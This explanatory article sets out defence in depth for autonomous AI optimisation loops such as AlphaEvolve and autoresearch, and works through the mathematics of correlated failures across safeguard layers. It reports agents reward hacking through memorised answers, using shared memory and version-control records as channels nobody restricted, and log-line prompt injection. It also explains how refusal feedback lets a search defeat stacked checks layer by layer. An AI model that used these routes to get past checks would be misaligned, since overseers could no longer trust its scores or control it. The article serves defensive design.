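# Defence in depth for autonomous AI systems: restriction, verification, budgets and human oversight

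## The system being contained and the four layers

Defence in depth means guarding a hazardous process with several imperfect safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Armies used it first, and nuclear engineers later made it a design principle. Developers now apply it to AI systems that act for hours with little human involvement, because each safeguard for such a system has known gaps.

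An autonomous optimisation system is an AI system that repeatedly proposes, tests and keeps changes or actions to raise a score, without a person directing each step. People run these systems because they find improvements that nobody would have thought to try. For the same reason, whoever starts one cannot list in advance what it will do. A layer is a safeguard that can stop, limit or reveal a harmful action. Four kinds of layer can surround such a system: a restriction on what it can try, a check on what it produces, a limit on what it can spend, and human oversight.

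### The loop

The system runs through four steps: propose, evaluate, select and repeat. A language model writes a candidate change. An evaluator, usually ordinary software, runs the candidate and scores it. A selection rule keeps or discards the candidate based on its score, and later proposals start from the candidates it keeps. Improvements therefore accumulate, as do any mistakes that the evaluator scores well.

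Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a large version of the loop, built to discover algorithms. Two Gemini models write candidate programs, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth. Automated evaluators run and score the programs, a database stores them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which ones go into the next prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying variation and the evaluator acting as the "fitness function". One scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another discovery cut the training time of Gemini, the model family the loop runs on, by 1%. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and, according to a later update to its announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025),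 to customers generally in July 2026.

A much smaller design, *autoresearch* by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), gives a coding agent a small language model to train on a single graphics processor and leaves it to experiment overnight. The design has three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation, fixed constants and evaluation code, and nobody changes it during a run. `train.py` holds the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters), and the agent can rewrite any of it. `program.md` holds instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better, so the agent keeps an edit if the number falls and otherwise restores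 the previous version. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

The analyst Janakiram MSV named this pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and gave it three components: one file the agent can modify, one objectively testable metric, and a fixed time limit per experiment (Fortune, 2026). In safety terms, these are a search-space restriction, a form of verification and a resource budget. The list omits human oversight, the role of the person who wakes up to the results.

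### One change, four layers

| Layer | Definition | Form in autoresearch | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-space restriction | An advance limit on what the system can edit, call, reach or propose | Only `train.py` is open to editing | Before the trial |
| Resource budget | A hard limit on time, computation, money, actions or queries to a checker | Five minutes of training per trial | During the trial |
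| Verification | A check of a proposed action or result against a requirement, by test, proof or a judging model | Bits per byte on held-back text | After the trial, before the agent keeps the edit |
| Human oversight | People approving, reviewing, interrupting or reversing what the system does | A person reads the log and the edits | Mostly the next morning |

Suppose the agent proposes to halve the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update to its parameters. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, so the idea is reasonable.

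The edit touches only `train.py`, so the search-space restriction allows it. This layer keeps the agent from changing the things that make a trial meaningful. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces a task instruction for the same repository that lists what is off limits: changes to the time budget, the amount of evaluation text, the function that computes the score or the data files, and new software packages. Other layers depend on nearly every item on that list. The restriction does not protect against a bad edit inside the permitted file, which is left to the later layers.

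How firmly the boundary holds depends on what enforces it. In autoresearch it is a written instruction, which a capable agent will normally follow but could break. AlphaEvolve's boundary is harder. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used the system, describes a marked block of code that alone may change, inside a harness that stays fixed across generations. Even a read-only evaluator leaves other channels open. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran Karpathy's loop on a commercial task with the scoring files locked. They found agents reading the work of parallel runs through shared version-control records and leaving notes for "future runs" in persistent memory, channels that nobody had thought to restrict.

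The trial then starts under a time limit. If the smaller batch makes the program crash or run over the limit, the agent records a failed experiment and moves on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the limit as a safety measure that stops any single failed experiment from consuming excessive resources. Karpathy's own reasons for it are scientific. Equal time makes trials comparable whatever the agent changes, and it steers the search towards the best model for the machine being used.

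A time budget doesn't check what a change does, so a change that does its damage in four minutes passes. The budget also depends on the restriction to keep the agent from rewriting the limit. Autoresearch is weak here because, although the constant that sets the five minutes is in the protected file, the training loop is in `train.py`, which the agent can edit and which also reports the score when run. The limit on each trial also doesn't limit the whole night's run. Fortune says the instructions include a stopping criterion, but the wording that Verdent, a software vendor, quotes from `program.md` has the agent continue until somebody stops it by hand. Askarbekuly and colleagues added an overall cap of thirty experiments or one hour, whichever came first.

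The score arrives after five minutes, and the system keeps the smaller batch if bits per byte have fallen. Verification is meant to stop changes that do not work, but it can do so only if the evaluator is intact and the score measures what its designers care about. The restriction can protect the evaluator, but no other automatic layer can ensure that the score is the right one, which is why *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* calls correctness inseparable from the specification of the scoring function. AlphaEvolve's work on chip design had a second check for this purpose. When the system proposed a leaner version of an arithmetic circuit, Google DeepMind required separate verification that the circuit still computed the right answers before engineers integrated it into an upcoming processor.

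Autoresearch checks a training run after it finishes, which suits a trial that a person can undo. No one can know a run's score without running it, and a bad run uses five minutes of one graphics processor. An agent that deletes records or sends payments needs an action gate, which allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before it runs.

In the morning a person reads the log. The halved batch is a one-line edit, and anyone who knows the field can judge it in seconds. Human oversight exists to catch and reverse problems that the score cannot capture, and it depends on all the other layers. Karpathy restricts the agent to one file partly to keep the edits "reviewable". The score narrows a hundred trials to the few dozen or fewer worth reading, and the time limit restricts how many trials there can be.

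In the default set-up, the person cannot approve anything in advance. The instructions forbid the agent to pause and ask whether it should continue, since the human "might be asleep". Karpathy also advises users to "disable all permissions", which probably means turning off the prompts a coding tool shows before running a command, because an unattended run would stall at the first one.

People also shape the run before it begins, through the instructions they write. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured how much such direction matters when an agent's task is to build difficult tests for other AI agents. Without human direction, the agent built a nearly useless test, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When the agent was given one sentence of direction, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on one test and 90.7 on another. A detailed specification and a curated set of sources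 lowered those scores to 65.9 and 84.4. The comparison with 98 is loose, because the undirected agent also picked its own subject. All these figures concern the quality of research, but they suggest that a person who only reads the morning log has given up much of their influence.

Another edit might by mistake let some of the held-back text into the training data. It passes restriction because it touches only the permitted file, and it stays within budget because it finishes in five minutes. It also passes verification with an excellent score, because the model was trained on text that the evaluator uses, and the loop will then build on the mistake. The person overseeing the system has to notice the problem from one good score in a long list. They may investigate an implausibly large improvement, but probably not a modest one.

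### From trenches to Swiss cheese

The term defence in depth comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. *Defense in Depth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces its path from there. Engineers at Hanford, the wartime plutonium works in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. A 1957 government study of reactor accidents, quoted in NRC (2016), held that even a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The modern phrase appeared at Hanford in 1958 and reached civilian reactors in 1965. The industry now sorts its protections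 into five levels.

The best-known image of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's (2000) comparison of defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when "the holes in many layers momentarily line up" and a hazard passes through. Some holes come from active failures (slips and violations by people at work) and others from latent conditions (weaknesses that designers or managers built into the system long before).

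The picture is easy to remember but rather imprecise. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly from health care, who said they knew the model well. Asked how it suggests making a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were correct, but the gap is wide, and adding a slice is the step that defence in depth recommends.

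The holes in a layer can be measured by its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer in the stack fails to stop, which is what matters to anyone relying on the stack. Mediocre layers can have a very low joint miss rate if each catches what the others miss. If they all miss the same actions, adding more layers hardly lowers the joint miss rate.

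Layers show correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if they were independent. This can happen when layers rely on the same information. In the overnight run, the automatic check and the morning review both rely on a single number, so whatever corrupts that number, such as the leaked text, tends to get past both. It can also happen when layers share a component. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, one Meta model built the tests and also judged their quality, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the tests and the judgment of their quality.

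### Three sources of harm

Perneger notes that Reason's model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That suits a hospital, where nobody is looking for holes in the defences. An autonomous optimisation system can also do harm by accident, but its search for a higher score can lead it into those holes, and an outsider may be steering it there.

**Random error** comes from the ordinary fallibility of software and models. The agent may misread a result or write a bug, or a trial may score slightly better because of lucky starting values, so the loop keeps an edit that does nothing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage computer clusters, classes such cases as "benign failure" and includes feedback loops, such as a repair routine that repeatedly restarts the same service. These errors don't tend to occur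 more often where the defences have gaps. The layers need to be varied enough to err in different places, and last month's miss rate remains a fair guide to next month's as long as the work stays similar.

**A search for a higher score** can lead to reward hacking, where a candidate earns a high score without doing the task that the score stands for. This can happen with no ill intent anywhere in the system. The selection step keeps whatever scores well, so if a candidate scores well because of a gap in the evaluator, the loop keeps it and builds on it.

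Askarbekuly and colleagues found a clear case of an agent lowering its error score with memorised answers. Their agents had to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using a noisy speech transcript, and divide the transcript by verse. Over three runs each, OpenAI's Codex averaged an error of 0.0071 and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.0783, so Codex appeared to be far better. But the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse identifiers, largely memorised answers to individual test items, while the Claude programs contained none. Neither agent could edit the scoring script, but Codex could lower its score without doing so.

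For a second study, the researchers added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, but because they made all four changes together, it is unclear which one was responsible. Codex did better than Claude Code at finding and dividing verses in the hidden data (an error of 0.085 against 0.121), so it had been able to do the real task from the start.

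AlphaEvolve's users have met the same problem under a stricter restriction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, explains that AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but reports that some candidates still raised the score in "non-functional ways".

A miss rate measured on ordinary edits is too optimistic for this source of harm, because the loop keeps proposing edits and retains the ones that score best. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high-scoring options, including ones its designers did not intend, and a hundred trials a night applies more of it than ten. The stack therefore needs at least one check whose results are never fed back into the loop. Li and colleagues built such a check for an agent that earned credit for tests that other models failed, and so could have gained credit by making the tests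 impossible. They required a reference solution to score at least 0.9 before they admitted a test, capped the agent at ten submissions per round, and tried the finished tests on outside models whose results the agent never saw. Using another AI agent to find hacks looks less promising for now, because current research agents were not good enough at locating where the hacking had occurred on HackBench, the benchmark Li and colleagues built for this purpose.

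**A deliberate adversary** wants to cause a particular harm and chooses how to cause it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts attackers by their access. External attackers plant material that the agent will later read, such as a web page. User-level attackers can write to the agent directly. Internal attackers can reach its components, including its memory or the model itself. Outsiders have few ways to attack a self-contained overnight training run but many ways to attack an agent that reads tickets, logs or websites. Podala Narasimha describes how a single log line written by an attacker can become a command that the agent carries out with its own credentials.

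Podala Narasimha argues that designers should not count the model as a safeguard, and that every control must hold even when an attacker fully directs the agent. This is a design argument, without measured success rates. The approach also covers a model with harmful aims of its own, because a locked file stays locked whether the agent is following an attacker or pursuing those aims.

A low miss rate also protects less well against an adversary than against random error. A stack that misses one harmful action in a thousand is very good protection against random error, but someone who can find that one action will use it every time. Each refusal gives them a little more information about where the gap is. Limits on the number of attempts therefore become part of the defence, though they look like routine administration in an overnight training run.

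## What probability theory says about stacking imperfect layers

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that each of the four layers misses 10% of harmful actions, and that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more or less likely. Each layer then lets through a tenth of the harmful actions that reach it, so all four together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of harmful actions, or one in 10,000.

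This multiplication argument is the main quantitative case for defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies it to the techniques that developers use to make AI models safe. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% risk, while ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) applies the argument to action gates. If a layer of fixed rules misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a language model judge misses 10.5%, only about 1.4% should get past both, provided their errors are independent.

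The argument depends on the techniques failing independently. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten always fail together, the risk stays at 0.1, the same as with one technique.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates also works only where any single layer can stop an action. Under that rule, any single layer can also stop a harmless action. If each of four layers independently blocks 5% of harmless actions, the stack blocks 18.5% of them. A designer who finds that rate too high may let the layers vote instead, but then the stack's miss rate is no longer the product of the layers' miss rates.

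### A shared cause

Layers can fail together when one event disables them all. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems they were supposed to replace. For an AI agent, the event might be an outage of the logging service that both an automatic monitor and a human reviewer rely on.

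The simplest formula for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) still allows for its use where data on shared failures are scarce, which is the usual position with AI systems. Call each layer's miss rate Q. A share β of those misses comes from a cause that disables every layer at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to that layer. The stack can then miss a harmful action in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or all n layers happen to miss for their own separate reasons:

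joint miss rate ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If Q is 10% and β is one tenth, the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the separate causes contribute 0.09⁴, which is less than 0.0001. Four layers together therefore miss about 1% of harmful actions, roughly a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying their individual miss rates.

Extra layers soon add little. Under the same assumptions, two layers miss 1.81%, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.007%, and adding more layers of this kind cannot bring the figure below 1%. Even if only one miss in a thousand has a shared cause (β = 0.001), the joint miss rate of four layers is double the 0.01% that independence would give.

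A new layer's accuracy can therefore matter less than whether it shares a cause of failure with the existing layers. A fifth layer that misses 10% of harmful actions and shares the common cause leaves the joint miss rate at just over 1%. One that misses 50%, but for unrelated reasons, cuts it to 0.5%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that a less reliable technique that fails differently from existing ones will often deserve more research effort than a reliable one that fails in the same ways.

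The beta-factor model is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling all the layers. The NRC builds its own plant models on the alpha-factor model, which uses incident records to estimate how often exactly one, two, three or more components fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 10%. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from causes that disable all three, the beta-factor model gives a joint miss rate of 1.07%. If instead 8% of each layer's misses come from causes that disable exactly two layers, and only 2% from causes that disable all three, the alpha-factor model gives 0.38%. Independence would give 0.1%. Relying on β alone therefore tends to overstate the danger when most shared causes disable only some of the layers.

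Estimates can also err in the other direction. Analysts must decide which components might share a cause, and they usually group only similar components within one system, partly because engineers collect the data that way. NRC records a failure across such groups at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, when the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which are meant to be diverse. NRC advises against modelling such cases explicitly because the data are too sparse, and accepts that the resulting estimates may be too low.

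### Actions that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together even when they share no component and no single event affects them all. Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions can fail together even if the teams work in complete isolation, because some inputs are hard for every team.

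The proof is short, and it carries over from programs to layers. Imagine all the layers that engineers might have built for a certain job. Let θ(x), the difficulty of a harmful action x, be the share of those layers that would miss it. Now pick two layers at random from this population, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. Each misses action x with probability θ(x), so both miss it with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate over all harmful actions is the average of this square. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

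joint miss rate of two layers = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over harmful actions, weighted by how often each occurs, and (E[θ])² is the figure from the multiplication argument. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every harmful action is equally difficult. Difficulty almost always varies, so even two layers built in perfect isolation will almost always miss more than that figure.

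Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². It is higher because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

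With coins the discrepancy is tiny. It becomes enormous when most actions are easy to catch and a few are very hard. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.91. Each layer misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1 of them, the same 10% as before. The variance is 0.0729, so two layers jointly miss 8.29%, not 1%. For four layers the joint miss rate is the average of θ⁴:

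0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.069

The stack misses about 6.9% of harmful actions, nearly 700 times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. Only one easy action in a hundred million gets through all four layers, but more than two thirds of the hard ones do. Each further layer removes only 9% of what remains, so the designer would need 74 layers in total to reach 0.01%.

Later layers add little protection because the first layer catches nearly all the easy harmful actions. One in ten harmful actions is hard to catch, but 91% of those the first layer misses are hard. The second layer therefore misses 83% of the actions that reach it, far more than its average miss rate suggests.

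Low miss rates do not prevent this effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs picked independently both fail 0.37% of the time, whereas multiplying their individual failure rates would give 0.0034%.

The same skew undermines voting. If three layers from the 6.9% example vote and the majority decides whether to block, they miss 9.8% of harmful actions. That is hardly better than one layer alone, because most layers get the hard actions wrong and outvote any layer that gets them right. Eckhardt and Lee construct cases in which adding voters makes a system steadily worse. Even in a milder case, where no input makes more than a tenth of the program versions fail, they found that five voting versions improve on one by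 about two orders of magnitude, whereas five independent versions would improve on it by more than five orders. They had to invent the difficulty figures because nobody had measured any.

Ordinary testing and repair can fail to fix the misses on hard actions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. In the 6.9% example, this could happen if the engineers fixed every miss among the easy actions and none among the hard ones. Each layer's miss rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%, but the joint miss rate would stay at 6.9%.

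Shared causes and shared difficulty are closely related mathematically. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* models common-cause failures in hardware by letting the chance of failure vary with the operating environment, just as difficulty varies between inputs. A shared cause that disables every layer is then a condition under which every action has difficulty 1. The remedies differ, though. An engineer can remove a shared cause by giving two monitors separate logging services. If an action is difficult for both monitors because it looks exactly like routine maintenance, separating their components won't help.

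### Layers built to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes layers of one kind, such as four language models with the same instructions to judge the same actions. A locked file and a human reviewer don't come from one population, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this. They gave each method of building a component its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. For a layer built by each method:

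joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same actions tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if actions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The multiplication argument is exactly right when the covariance is zero, and when it is negative the stack fails less often than independence would predict.

The 10% example shows how much the overlap between the two layers' hard actions matters. Each layer still misses 91% of its own hard actions and 1% of the rest, and only the overlap changes.

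| Share of harmful actions that are hard for both layers | Covariance | Joint miss rate of two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same actions are hard for both) | +0.0729 | 8.29% |
| 5% | +0.0324 | 4.24% |
| 1% (the overlap that chance would produce) | 0 | 1.00% |
| 0% (no action is hard for both) | −0.0081 | 0.19% |

The best and worst cases differ by a factor of more than forty, even though each layer tested alone would score the same in every row. For more than two layers, the joint miss rate is the average of the product of all their difficulties, so checking the layers in pairs isn't enough to determine it.

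Negative covariance is hard to rely on. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment that produced it, but they call the case contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They argue that using deliberately different methods should work better than repeating one method, provided the methods are equally reliable. For example, a system might have five components, succeed if any one of them does, and draw on three equally good methods. Splitting the components two, two and one across the methods should then work better than splitting them three, one and one.

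The proviso about equal reliability matters because a layer can have very different weaknesses from its partner and still be so unreliable overall that two copies of the better method would be safer. Two inferior but complementary methods may also be safer than any combination of the two best. Littlewood and colleagues add that designers seldom know enough about their methods to tell which case applies. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule of this kind for systems that need two out of three components to agree.

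Diversity is therefore worth aiming for, but it cannot be put directly into a calculation. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers of autonomous vehicles to use diverse components, not to assume that these fail independently, and to base estimates of the correlation between failures on experimental data where they can. Yang has since measured this correlation for action gates.

### Many attempts

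A joint miss rate applies to a single harmful attempt, but an autonomous system may make many. If each attempt independently gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With the ideal joint miss rate of 0.01% and 10,000 harmful attempts, that chance is about 63%.

Every row of this table describes four layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, but the three models give very different times before a harmful action is likely to get past all four.

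| How the layers fail | Joint miss rate | Harmful attempts before a miss becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | About 6,900 |
| A tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause | 1.0% | 69 |
| A tenth of harmful actions are hard for every layer | 6.9% | 10 |

N counts only harmful attempts, so making them rarer helps as much as an equal proportional reduction in the joint miss rate. If one action in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 harmful attempts correspond to ten million actions. A single overnight training run will never come near that number, but 10,000 agents that each take a thousand actions a day will reach it in a day.

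The formula also requires each attempt to be independent of the others. If a fixed rule blocks an agent's command, it will block the identical command every time. Repeating the command may eventually succeed against a judge whose answers vary from one call to the next.

### Why testing can't establish a very low rate

An operator could test the whole stack without relying on the theory, by attacking it with known harmful actions and counting how many get through. This works well for finding a bad stack. If the true joint miss rate is 6.9%, about seven of the first hundred test actions will get past all four layers, which is enough to show that multiplying the layers' individual miss rates gave the wrong answer.

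Confirming a good stack is much harder. If the joint miss rate is p, the chance that the stack stops all of n independent test actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a miss, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.01%, the stack must stop about 30,000 independent harmful actions in a row. If one gets through, the test needs about 47,000 actions in total.

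Littlewood and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free trials, and one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Engineers completed such a test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original target for that software was one failure in ten thousand demands. The method is impractical for aviation, where flight-control software must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

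Testing each layer separately takes fewer cases than testing the whole stack, but combining the results by multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, which is the assumption in doubt. A few hundred cases are enough to show that a layer misses roughly 10%, and four such layers would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that, for redundant software with very low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. They also found that models which extrapolate from a program's improvement during debugging do not remove the need for excessive testing.

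Even a clean run of 30,000 tests may no longer apply once the program changes. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after any repair and restarting the count, because a faulty repair could do unlimited harm. Language model judges can change without anyone repairing them. Yang requested a particular model as one judge and found that a different version had answered in 50 of 112 batches.

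The test actions must also resemble the harmful actions that the system will produce. Yang's layer of fixed rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in one collection, after rules had been added to cover gaps that its cases exposed. It missed 52.9% in an outside collection about cloud services, databases and similar systems. The miss rate was higher because the actions were different, not because anyone was trying to evade the rules in either collection.

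### Where the harmful actions come from

All the models above treat harmful actions as draws from a fixed pool. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive at random, independently of one another, and with frequencies that don't change. Random errors by an agent fit this assumption reasonably well.

If hard-to-catch harmful actions score well, a search for higher scores will increase their share of the harmful proposals. In the four-layer example, if that share rises from 10% to 50%, the joint miss rate rises from 6.9% to 34%, although no layer has become worse. If every harmful proposal is hard to catch, the miss rate reaches 69%. The operator would not see this in the layers' own records, because a missed action raises no alarm.

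A deliberate adversary needs only one gap, so the average matters even less. How soon they find it depends partly on whether they can work on one layer at a time, which the formulas leave out. Yang presents the measured figures as describing a particular set of actions, not the worst case, because someone who knows the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all.

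## Arguments for and against layering when the system searches for gaps

Developers stack safeguards mainly because no single safeguard is good enough. Dung and Mai cite the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. They also cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a language model. Because the methods were stacked, the experiment counts against the combination as well as against each method. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports defence in depth as a research strategy, arguing that no one brilliant idea will solve AI safety and that solving it will take layers and a lot of infrastructure work, before and after deployment.

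A layer can also help without stopping the system, by slowing it down or leaving a record of its actions. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to do some harm, and a weak monitor has a 20% chance of detecting each one. If those chances are independent, the monitor detects at least one step 89% of the time. That is only useful if somebody can act on the alarm before the tenth step.

Different methods can cover different failures, too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that checks on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise poisoned information the agent has already taken in, and that actions still need checking when the information is clean. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides some experimental support for combining methods. It tested filtering a model's training data together with circuit-breaking, which trains the model so that its internal representations break down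 in undesirable situations. Adding circuit-breaking to filtering made models more resistant to attacks that put examples in the prompt and to attacks on the model's internal activity, but it added slight protection at best against attempts to tamper with the model itself.

### What changes when the system searches

Accident models treat harmful actions as random draws. For example, they assume that a pump doesn't fail because its backup is broken. But an autonomous optimisation system keeps trying, so any harmful action that takes effect has been selected for its ability to get past the layers.

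Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a similar problem with human attackers. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A conventional assessment predicts plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on limiting the damage from B. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. The attacker's chance of success rises from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), although neither plan has become easier. The defender would also have done better to split the budget between the two plans, which in the example saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 when all the money goes to B.

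Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. How often that attacker succeeds depends on their patience, which the defender can't learn by inspecting the defences. An AI agent that attempted a harmful action only when it expected to get past the defences would likewise succeed more often than a test with ordinary harmful actions suggests.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on designing advanced AI, argues that designers should not run a search for harmful options. They can instead direct an AI so that it wants good outcomes, or limit it so that it does not think or act where its aims are unreliable. Barriers that oppose an AI are only a fallback, which might add a little safety if the rest fails. Most of the layers around an autonomous optimisation system are barriers of this kind. But the advice is hard to follow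 with current optimisation loops, because the search that finds real improvements also finds gaps in the evaluator.

### The staged search

The protection a stack gives against a search depends heavily on what the system learns from a refusal. Suppose four layers each independently miss 10% of harmful actions. A system that learns only that the stack refused has to find a proposal that gets past all four layers at once. Each try has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, so the search takes 10,000 tries on average.

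Now suppose that the system reports which layer refused each proposal, and that the searcher can keep whatever got past the earlier layers while changing the rest. Getting past the first layer takes ten tries on average. The searcher keeps that part of the proposal and works on the second layer, which also takes ten tries on average, and so on. Getting past all four layers takes an average of 37 tries rather than 40, because the try that gets past one layer also counts as the first try at the next.

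| What the searcher learns from each refusal | Average tries, four layers | Average tries, five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the stack refused | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Whether the proposal got past the first two layers | 199 | 1,099 |
| Which layer refused first | 37 | 46 |
| The verdict of every layer | 20 | 22 |

With no feedback, a fifth layer multiplies the work by ten. With full feedback it adds two tries.

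The last three rows make the strong assumption that the searcher can fix one problem without bringing back another. If every change made to get past the second layer meant that the first might block the attempt again, the searcher would again need 10,000 tries, even if each refusal named the layer. Real stacks presumably fall between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that each try uses few resources and that the layers return the same result for the same attempt each time.

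*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic version of this calculation. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes an average of fifty billion billion attempts. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes an average of 500 attempts.

The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes a flaw in a standard that several router manufacturers used. An eight-digit PIN should allow 100 million possibilities, but the last digit was a checksum calculated from the other seven, and the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were right. An attacker could therefore guess the two halves separately, with at most 10,000 tries for the first and 1,000 for the second, or 11,000 in all.

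### What a refusal should reveal

A refusal should therefore give the agent as little information as possible. The message can be just "refused", without the layer or the reason, and the full explanation can go to a log that only people can read. Response time can also reveal which layer refused, for example if a rule layer answers instantly and a judging model takes several seconds, so the stack should run every layer before it replies.

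Withholding feedback makes honest work harder, because an agent that has made an innocent mistake can't correct it without knowing what was wrong. An optimisation loop also needs at least a score to improve on. The designer can withhold the verdicts of the safety checks, but a check that supplies the score guides the search, so it shouldn't count as a full layer against it.

The second consequence is that the run should end after repeated refusals. If the fifth refusal ends it, the searcher in the four-layer example gets through in about 0.5% of runs when each refusal names the layer, and in about 0.05% when it doesn't. Allowing ten refusals raises the 0.5% to 3.4%. These figures assume that every run starts afresh. If the agent can leave notes for its successors, as Askarbekuly and colleagues found agents doing, it keeps its progress and gets through in about eight runs on average. The operator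 therefore has to count refusals across runs and clear any memory the runs share.

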